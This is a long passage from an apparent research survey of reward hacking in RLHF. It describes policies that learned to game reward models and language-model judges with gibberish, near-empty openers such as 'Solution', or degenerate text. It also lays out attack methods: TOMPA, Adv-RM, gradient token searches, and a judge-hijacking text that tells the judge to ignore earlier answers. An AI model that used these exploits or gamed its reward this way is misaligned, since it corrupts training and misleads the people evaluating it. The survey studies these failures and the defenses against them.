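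A frequency bias could help explain why random tokens score badly. Drawing tokens with equal probability produces mostly rare ones, since most tokens in the vocabulary are rare. If so, garbage made of common words would get a smaller penalty. None of these studies tested this directly.

Preference data can also teach a reward model to penalize particular kinds of bad text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes hand-written probes of an older 7-billion-parameter reward model, which gave lower scores to repeated text and to web addresses. A reader of the post checked the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected response contained a web address, against 199 where only the chosen response did. The model had therefore learned a crude rule that usually matched the preferences in those pairs. It also scored an irrelevant joke above "I don't know", the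 intended answer, and gave a correct answer a higher score when "Thank you. No problem!" followed it.

### Near-empty answers and language-model judges

Some developers use an ordinary language model as a judge in place of a reward model. The judge writes a verdict on the material in its prompt, and software converts the verdict into a reward. A scalar reward model instead has a head that outputs a score. In maths training, the judge's prompt typically contains the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and a verdict of "yes" earns a reward of 1. Because a judge and a scalar reward model produce their outputs differently, a failure in one does not imply a failure in the other.

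Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten responses with almost no content. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", some in other languages. None of these answers any question, so every "yes" is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over the ten responses and five sets of questions, and the rate for the worst combination.

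| Judge | Average false positives | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as a correct answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low false positive rates and gave accurate verdicts, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts sometimes helped, but on grade-school maths it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's false positive rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

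Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for maths than for general reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on the grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. One explanation is that the judge had been checking the reference answer against the question and largely ignoring the response.

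The effect of the prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between studies. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 maths problems. In that test, the same Qwen judge accepted stray symbols only 0.4% of the time and never accepted gibberish. The study's prompt for general-purpose judges did not contain the question. A false positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and needs to be measured again if either changes.

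Smaller judges did worse in that study. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model accepted stray symbols 44.4% of the time, and a DeepSeek model of the same size accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted each of six representative kinds of fake answer about 1% of the time or less. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because these models write no reasoning that a fake answer could mislead.

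Zhao and colleagues retrained Master-RM, the judge in the last row of the table, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, which they labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, so the training generalized to near-empty answers that the judge had not seen. Its agreement with human verdicts stayed high. A fixed test can't show whether this protection would hold against a search for responses that fool the judge. Hein and colleagues protected image classifiers by training them on plain noise, and that protection failed against a search for inputs that fooled them.

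More recent judges can reject nearly every kind of fake answer and still accept one particular string most of the time. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of fake answer on the same 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of them, "True" on 0.4% and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2% and the other strings almost never. Qwen3.6-35B would have looked safe if the test set had left out "{". Even within one kind of fake answer, the acceptance rate for a single string could differ from the average by up to 67 percentage points.

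A judge that compares two answers has another weakness, because both answers sit inside its prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction, on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. A hand-written text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

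The winning text contains a command to ignore the earlier answers, followed by a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. The judge tends to choose the first of these identical blanks, which the text has labelled with the null model's identifier. This trick depends on a rival answer being in the same prompt. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the result is weak evidence of how such a model would score the same text.

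### What random sampling leaves out

For scalar reward models, the most direct test of plain garbage is a baseline in the attack study by Zhang and colleagues, in which none of 800 random strings of 2,048 tokens outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all such strings would do so. The chance of seeing none in 800 draws is

$$(1-p)^{800}$$

The chance of seeing no success stays above 5% as long as $p$, the chance of success on each draw, is below about 0.37%. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{10,460}$ strings of this length, so about $10^{10,457}$ of them could be successes. Even if a thousand times as many draws produced no success, that number would fall only to about $10^{10,454}$. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the test about the highest score among all such strings.

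Random strings are also very similar in structure. A typical one contains about 2,030 different tokens in no particular order. Strings with long repetitions or a few recurring fragments, like the optimized string shown earlier, are such a tiny share of all possible strings that random sampling would never produce one.

Scoring every one-token response avoids the sampling problem, but the highest score can change quickly as responses get longer. In the Gemma model, the best single token scored 4.6. Christian and colleagues used the model's gradients to guide a search over three-token responses to the same prompt and found "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.4.

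## Attack experiments: searching for garbage that scores high

Attack experiments use a reward model's scores or gradients to search for text that it overrates. Researchers have used these searches to find gibberish that leading reward models score far above good answers, even though random tokens almost never outscore those answers. The results depend heavily on the search method and the maximum text length.

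### Short strings found with gradients

The search that produced "\*\* LIFE." starts from a string such as a row of x's. It uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries the promising ones and repeats, keeping the number of tokens fixed. Christian and colleagues also ran it on strings of up to about 20 tokens, using the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the prompt "What is the best thing ever?".

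The highest-scoring result, at 9.7, began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another search started from sensible sentences about everyone having their own preferences and produced a garbled version of the same opinion that scored 9.3. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one result contained praise for itself ("This famous response WINS!") and scored 7.5.

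These strings are bad writing, but they are still recognizably about the question. Christian and colleagues also searched for the lowest-scoring strings and found short, meaningless code fragments that scored about −16 to −17. The longer high-scoring strings gained little over the three-token "\*\* LIFE.", which had already reached 9.4 on a similar prompt. These results come from a handful of searches on one small reward model, run with limited computing power.

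### A policy trained to write gibberish

Zhang and colleagues' Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) searched among much longer strings, of up to 2,048 tokens. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text that scores well, which required only the reward model's scores, not its gradients.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's text as written, and because the policy starts out fluent, training begins by exploring fluent text. TOMPA adds a fixed token substitution between the two models. One version passes the policy's token numbers directly to the reward model, whose vocabulary usually assigns those numbers to different tokens. The other replaces each token using a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary. Either way, a fluent answer from the policy reaches the reward model as gibberish, and the policy learns by trial and error which gibberish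 scores well.

For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes over 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, or about 800,000 scored responses. They then generated eight responses to each of 100 other prompts and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

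The attacks targeted two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters each. The one built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how accurately reward models pick the better response.

| Reward model | Text | Average score | Gap to GPT-5 | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | |
| Llama | Random tokens | −3.42 | −20.90 | 0% |
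| Llama | TOMPA, same token numbers | +33.64 | +16.16 | 97.6% |
| Llama | TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +26.30 | 100% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 answers | +8.12 | | |
| Qwen | Random tokens | −7.94 | −16.06 | 1.0% |
| Qwen | TOMPA, same token numbers | +16.86 | +8.74 | 97.9% |
| Qwen | TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +14.81 | +6.69 | 92.9% |

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so it means little that +33.64 is nearly double GPT-5's score, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. The gaps between scores are more informative. The Llama model scores GPT-5's answers about 21 points above random tokens, and the gibberish from the shuffled version another 26 points above GPT-5's answers.

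The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 26 points into a preference probability of

$$\sigma(26)\approx 1-5\times 10^{-12}$$

Nearly any reader would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish every time, but the scores imply that a person would choose it only about once in 200 billion comparisons.

The size of the error varies between prompts and models. For the five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama model gave the gibberish 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63, a gap of 13 points. On the same prompt, the Qwen model gave its own gibberish 15.56 and GPT-5's story 14.38, which implies only a 76% probability that a person would prefer the gibberish.

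When the attack failed on the Qwen model, it tended to fail for all eight responses to a prompt. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of the 800 responses lost to GPT-5, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which every response lost. The eight responses to a prompt usually scored within about 1.5 points of each other. GPT-5's answers to those six prompts may have scored higher than this kind of gibberish could.

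The winning text for the dog story repeats strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. Against the same Llama model, the version with unchanged token numbers often repeated a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that the tokenizer's developers set aside for later use. A filter for reserved tokens could catch that text, but it would miss text made of ordinary code words.

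Code words were also among the lowest-scoring answers in the tests by Christian and colleagues. Those tests used other reward models and much shorter strings, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a token's score on its own is a poor predictor of the score of a long string of such tokens.

### Random tokens, an untrained policy and shorter strings

These results probably don't come from the reward models overrating anything strange, because the random-token strings used as a baseline scored far below GPT-5's answers on both models. The random strings' 1% win rate on the Qwen model amounts to eight responses. Random strings scored between about −9 and −7 on that model, so GPT-5's answer must have scored unusually low on at least one prompt.

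To test whether the shuffle itself creates high-scoring text, Zhang and colleagues passed an untrained policy's responses through it. The Llama model gave them an average score of −18.15, and nine of 800 beat GPT-5. The shuffle stayed the same throughout training, so the rise to +43.78 came from changes in the policy.

The untrained policy's text scored even lower than random tokens. This may be partly because a fixed shuffle turns each common word into the same odd token every time, which makes the text repetitive as well as meaningless. The low starting point didn't stop the search, because training only needs some of the eight responses to a prompt to score higher than the others.

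Zhang and colleagues also truncated finished responses from the version with unchanged token numbers at every 256 tokens and scored each truncated response. The shortest had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.48, and above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

They conclude that the high score depends on length, but cutting a response also changes how it ends. The policy trained on responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so it may have learned an ending that produces the high score. Removing text from the beginning instead would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer who had scored only the first 1,792 tokens of these responses would have seen nothing alarming.

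### How the search differs from ordinary training

TOMPA proves that high-scoring gibberish exists for two leading reward models and that 800,000 scored responses are enough to find it reliably. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the policy starts out writing fluent text and no substitution turns its answers into gibberish.

In ordinary training, the KL penalty applies to the same text that the reward model scores. In TOMPA, a standard KL penalty would apply to the policy's text before the substitution, so it would not directly penalize the gibberish. Suppose a policy wrote one of these strings without any substitution, and each of its 2,048 tokens had a one-in-10,000 chance under the reference model. Even with a small weight of $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty would be 189 points. The gibberish gains only 26 points over a good answer, so the policy would benefit only if $\beta$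 were below about 0.0014.

That estimate is probably too reassuring, because these strings are repetitive, and language models assign high probability to repeated text soon after the repetition begins. If the average token had a one-in-three chance, the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ would be about 22 points, and the gibberish would have a slightly higher net score.

Even then, training would have to reach the garbage through gradual changes to the policy, and the intermediate text would have to score well enough for the optimizer to continue toward it. The shortened TOMPA strings scored worse than good answers, which suggests that training can't follow at least some paths there. An attack experiment can't measure how often an ordinary training run finds a path that works.

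### Searching for disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a different way, in an attack they call Adv-RM. Their policy writes ordinary text that the reward model reads directly, and its goal is to make two reward models disagree. Let $r_1$ be the score from the target and $r_2$ the score from a second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy's reward is

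$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a response with $r_1 = 3$ and $r_2 = 0$ gets a reward of 3, while one with $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = -2$ gets 20.5. The attack therefore favors text that the target model scores slightly above average and the second model scores very low, rather than text with the highest possible score from the target.

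The unequal weights and the threshold both matter. In a synthetic test that used a larger reward model as the gold standard, the full attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts. With equal weights on the two scores, success fell to 16%, probably because the policy could then find responses that both models scored highly, but to different degrees. Without the threshold, success fell to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attack's response above an ordinary one but a human or language-model judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, without knowing which method produced each response. Two language models judged 128 prompts, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

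| Target | Success by human judgment | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 13% to 20% of samples by human judgment, and a policy trained too long on the reward succeeded on 18% to 24%.

The 24% in the table is a reason to be cautious about language-model judges. A researcher who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the 70-billion-parameter model resisted most of the attacks, but human judges found that it failed on most of them. The rule about consistent preferences explains part of the difference, but Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fool language-model judges.

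Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Only some of these responses are garbage in the sense of having no usable meaning. An answer without punctuation is annoying to read but may still be correct. A 79% success rate therefore means that people preferred an ordinary answer to 79% of the responses, not that 79% were nonsense.

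Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of the attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This suggests that a second reward model might catch garbage that fools the first, but the result is partly due to the design of the attacks. In the attack on Nemotron 340B, the policy was trained to write text that Llama-Nemotron 70B would score low, so the text was meant not to transfer to that model. The attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B gives better evidence, because it used a different second model and its text still did not score high on Nemotron 340B.

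Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the same design can miss garbage that both reward models overrate, because the policy gets little reward for writing it. They also found that disagreement between reward models tracks quality only when the disagreement is large, so small disagreements may not help an ensemble detect garbage.

### Searches that fail

A failed attack doesn't prove that a reward model is robust, as experiments in *Reward Under Attack* illustrate. The paper took wrong solutions to competition maths problems and searched for tokens that would raise their scores from process reward models, which range from 0 to 1. It optimized one string of tokens for eight solutions at once, then tested that string on eight solutions to problems from a different year.

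Adding 100 tokens raised the average score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. On the new problems, the string raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92, so it worked as a nearly universal suffix. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus", so they look more like a proof with the mathematics removed than like random gibberish.

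The same search barely worked on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, raising the score from 0.29 to 0.35 at best. The researchers suggest that the larger model is harder to exploit this way. On a Qwen model of the same size, the score fell from 0.66 without added tokens to 0.44 with 100 of them. They attribute this to the Qwen model using the lowest step score as its overall score, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low.

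The Qwen model was still easy to exploit, so the token search result is not good evidence that it is robust. When the same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the model's scores, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The token search missed this high-scoring worthless text because it could only add tokens to an existing wrong solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out.

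The size of the search also matters, because reward models can look misleadingly robust when the search is smaller, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They edited each rejected response step by step until it outscored the chosen response to the same prompt. They allowed up to 512 steps and scored 256 candidates at each one, for a maximum of about 131,000 per response.

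They compared three kinds of edit on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Crude edits delete, insert or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided edits swap tokens as Christian and colleagues did. Plausible word swaps use words that another language model suggests to fit the context. All three succeeded on more than 93% of responses. The plausible word swaps needed the fewest steps, 49 on average, compared with 94 for the gradient-guided edits and 98 for the crude edits. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to a reward model's internals.

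Their definition of success assumes that an edited bad response is still bad. However, a word swap could occasionally correct the error that made the response worse. This is unlikely to explain success rates near 100%, but it makes the result less clear-cut than if obvious gibberish had scored higher.

Adding text without a search was much less effective. Tamber and colleagues inserted random sentences from web pages and Wikipedia into good responses, and the score rose in only 2.3% of cases.

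### Retraining on the attacks

One remedy is to add the text these attacks find to the training data as rejected responses. Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response of above-average score and labelled the ordinary one as better, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked.

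The retrained model did as well as before on ordinary comparisons, with its RewardBench score going from 83.3 to 84.0. Policies trained on its rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. However, two rounds of attack and retraining raised the total computing time from 224 GPU-hours for conventional RLHF to 672.

More attack data made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are too similar, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. The two rounds show only that once the reward model had learned to reject the kinds of text that one attack tends to find, the same attack had trouble finding more. A different search could still succeed, and text that both reward models overrate could still score high.

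Tamber and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training reward models against different attacks and then running every attack on every model. The table shows the share of rejected responses that each attack made score higher than the chosen one.

| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
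| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps helped most against that same attack and also helped against crude edits, but it barely changed the success rate of plausible word swaps. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time even after the combined training, which also included inserted sentences and small disturbances to the model's input vectors.

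The combined training looks somewhat better when measured by the number of steps an attack took. It raised the average from 49 to 83 for plausible word swaps and from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps. Attacks were still possible, but the extra steps may help in practice because a training run has limited compute. The result is less clear-cut than the one Bukharin and colleagues got when they repeated their own attack.

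The results may differ partly because of how far each search can go. Tamber and colleagues trained on text with a single step of edits and then attacked with up to 512 steps. The standard of success may also matter, because Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge agreed that its response was worse.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) takes a similar approach but searches differently. It uses the reward model to steer a language model's word choices towards responses the reward model misjudges, then adds a small number of them, about 5%, to the training data. The retrained model handled the tested disturbances better, with little loss of accuracy. The paper explicitly does not claim that the model is robust in general.

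### Defenses since TOMPA

TOMPA appeared in April 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining reward models on their gibberish, but leave that to future work. Based on the results for image classifiers and Adv-RM, such training would probably stop the same attack. It is not yet known whether a new shuffle of the vocabulary would then lead the search to a different kind of gibberish.

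Newer defenses mostly target readable text. *HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's head without retraining the rest of the network. It starts from pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one, and uses them to estimate directions in the feature space that go with being fooled. It then removes those directions from the head's weights. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the edit is

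$$w' = w - \langle w,u\rangle\, u$$

After this edit, moving a text's features along $u$ no longer changes its score. If $u$ is the difference between the features of a flawed response and a good one, the two now score the same. A new gibberish string would lose its advantage only to the extent that it came from the same directions.

The benchmark that accompanies *HARVE* doesn't test whether this happens. Its 1,203 pairs cover fake authority, broken reasoning, flattery, off-topic answers and polished writing that hides errors. A fluent model might write any of these, and none resembles a TOMPA string.

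*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies edits that change a reward model's preference without changing the meaning of the text. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, to detect and reduce the effect. Its detector works on some kinds of edit absent from its calibration data, but the paper leaves entirely new families of edits to future work. TOMPA's gibberish would be especially far from the edits it studies, because gibberish has no original meaning to preserve.

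## Training runs: when policies drift into garbage and when they do not

Ordinary training runs sometimes end in garbage. The clearest cases had little or no KL penalty, or used a judge that accepts near-empty answers. Policies trained too long against a preference-based reward model more often write fluent text than garbage, but the text is worse than what they wrote earlier.

### Early runs with little or no KL penalty

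Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts by 24 tokens. In one experiment, the reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy produced the same continuation for all three excerpts shown in the paper: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

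Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for any kind of variety in its output. The text varied a little more but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly", and it scored equally well. With a KL penalty, which favours text that the starting model would write, the same classifier led to fluent, gushing text such as "He was a real hero to the people in town."

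A policy can stay fluent and still produce terrible text. In another run, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term while the researchers slept. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but with both flipped, the policy stayed close to natural language. By morning it was answering every prompt with sexually explicit text, which the human labellers had been told to rate lowest.

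The sentiment classifier had not learned from human preferences, so the gibberish shows only that a learned score can be exploited this way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained several policies against it to summarize Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even though their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually higher scores were associated with lower human preference.

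The published samples come from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting model was about 250 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise". Nearly every sample follows this template and ends with a misspelled plea for help. The text is awful, but a reader can still tell which post it summarizes, so it isn't degenerate in the way the GPT-2 output was.

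The weight of the penalty strongly affected how far a policy moved from its starting model. With the same reward model, weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policies, whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones, were 14 to 18 nats from their starting models. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.9 points of reward at 18 nats and 12.5 points at 250 nats. The policy that produced the bad samples probably had a much weaker penalty.

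### KL distance as a measure of pressure

Researchers often use KL distance to measure how hard an optimizer has pushed. For best-of-N sampling, a short calculation gives it without any training. Rank all the responses that the language model might write to a prompt by their reward, and let $u$ be the share that score no higher than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N responses has a $u$ below some value $t$ only if all N do, which has probability $t^N$. Its density is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, compared with 1 for a random response, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

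$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step follows because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. For $N = 512$, the result is $6.24 - 1.00 \approx 5.2$ nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with only two possible responses, each with probability one half. Even if selection always returns the better one, the distance is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the N samples, as is usual for long answers.

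Best-of-N also has a stricter limit, which matters more for garbage, because it can only return text that the language model wrote. If a string has probability $p$ under the language model, the chance that it appears among N samples is at most $Np$. The earlier example, a 100-token string with a one-in-10,000 chance at each token, has $p = 10^{-400}$. Even with 60,000 samples, the chance of seeing it is below $10^{-395}$, so its reward score hardly matters. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update changes what the policy is likely to write next.

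### Gold rewards and declining quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with KL distance. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

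The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly it is lost. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 6 nats, and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$, or 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, which is about 10 nats.

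Larger proxy reward models and more preference data made the decline in gold score milder. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

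KL distance is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did to reach the same reward. Some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot and barely increase the distance. The 250 nats in the summarization experiment is 48 times the KL distance of best-of-512, but that doesn't mean the optimization pressure was 48 times as great.

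*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how far a policy should move from its starting point for a given amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. On this account, the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would support about 2.3 more nats of KL distance.

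A declining gold score does not mean the text has turned into garbage. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-N answers selected by a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
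| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Most of the answers are wrong, but all are fluent. The gold model also made a mistake by scoring "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge". One riddle is weak evidence about average quality, but it shows that a gold score can rise while the answer gets worse. If the proxy and the gold model overrated the same garbage, the problem would not appear in the gold curve at all. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their artificial setting might not match real training.

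This kind of decline can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

### A newer policy trained for too long

Bukharin and colleagues also trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, which allows a comparison with their attack. In the synthetic setting, the policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, performed best at 50 steps and continued training to 150.

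The overtrained policy's responses to 128 test prompts were successful attacks 7.6% of the time by the usual standard of opposite rankings. Only 1.3%, or about two prompts, met a stricter standard, which required the small reward model to score a response above average and the gold model to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Most responses were high-quality, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The attack policy, trained to make two reward models disagree, succeeded on 100% of the test prompts by both standards.

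The gold model here was Llama-Nemotron 70B, which the same researchers later found rewarding long texts with gibberish in the middle. The 1.3% could therefore be too low if the overtrained policy sometimes wrote such text, though their description of the outputs makes a large error unlikely. Against the three leading reward models, human judges preferred the ordinary response about a fifth of the time, so overtraining did some damage there.

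### Recent collapses against learned judges

Language-model judges have produced more dramatic failures. Zhao and colleagues discovered the judges' weakness to near-empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a policy to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct.

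*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found a similar drift in ordinary maths training runs, using ten random seeds on each of two problem sets. Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty, and a few repeated a meaningless word. In one run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then collapsed to empty responses within about 20 more steps. Training against a hardened judge eliminated more than 99% of the accepted empty answers.

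Sometimes the garbage is only a small part of the text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write stories using its own checks as the reward. Non-English tokens and stray symbols appeared in otherwise fluent sentences, and a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 during training. With pairwise comparisons and a graded sequence of tasks, the measure fell to 7.5.

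The oldest failure recurred in *Manifold Percolation* (2025), where a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a sentiment-based reward was writing meaningless repetition by step 300. It earned a higher reward than a second policy that remained coherent. The second policy was trained with an extra term that kept its text close in meaning to the starting model's text, as measured by an embedding model.

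These cases are stronger evidence about judges and sentiment rewards than about scalar reward models trained on preferences. The closest match for preference-trained models is the process reward model in *Reward Under Attack*, whose score reached its maximum while the policy's accuracy fell to zero.

### Collapses with other causes

Training can produce similar-looking output even when no learned reward model is at fault, sometimes because the reward was badly chosen. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model according to how certain it was of each token. This can lead to degenerate text because a model can be very certain of text that doesn't solve the problem. In some runs, outputs grew to the maximum length of about 8,100 tokens, while in others they shrank to under 1,400. In one case, adding a KL penalty made outputs collapse to short lengths instead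 of long ones, without improving final accuracy.

Rewarding agreement has a related problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward goes to the most common response among several samples, the policy converges on the response it already favoured, even if that response is wrong.

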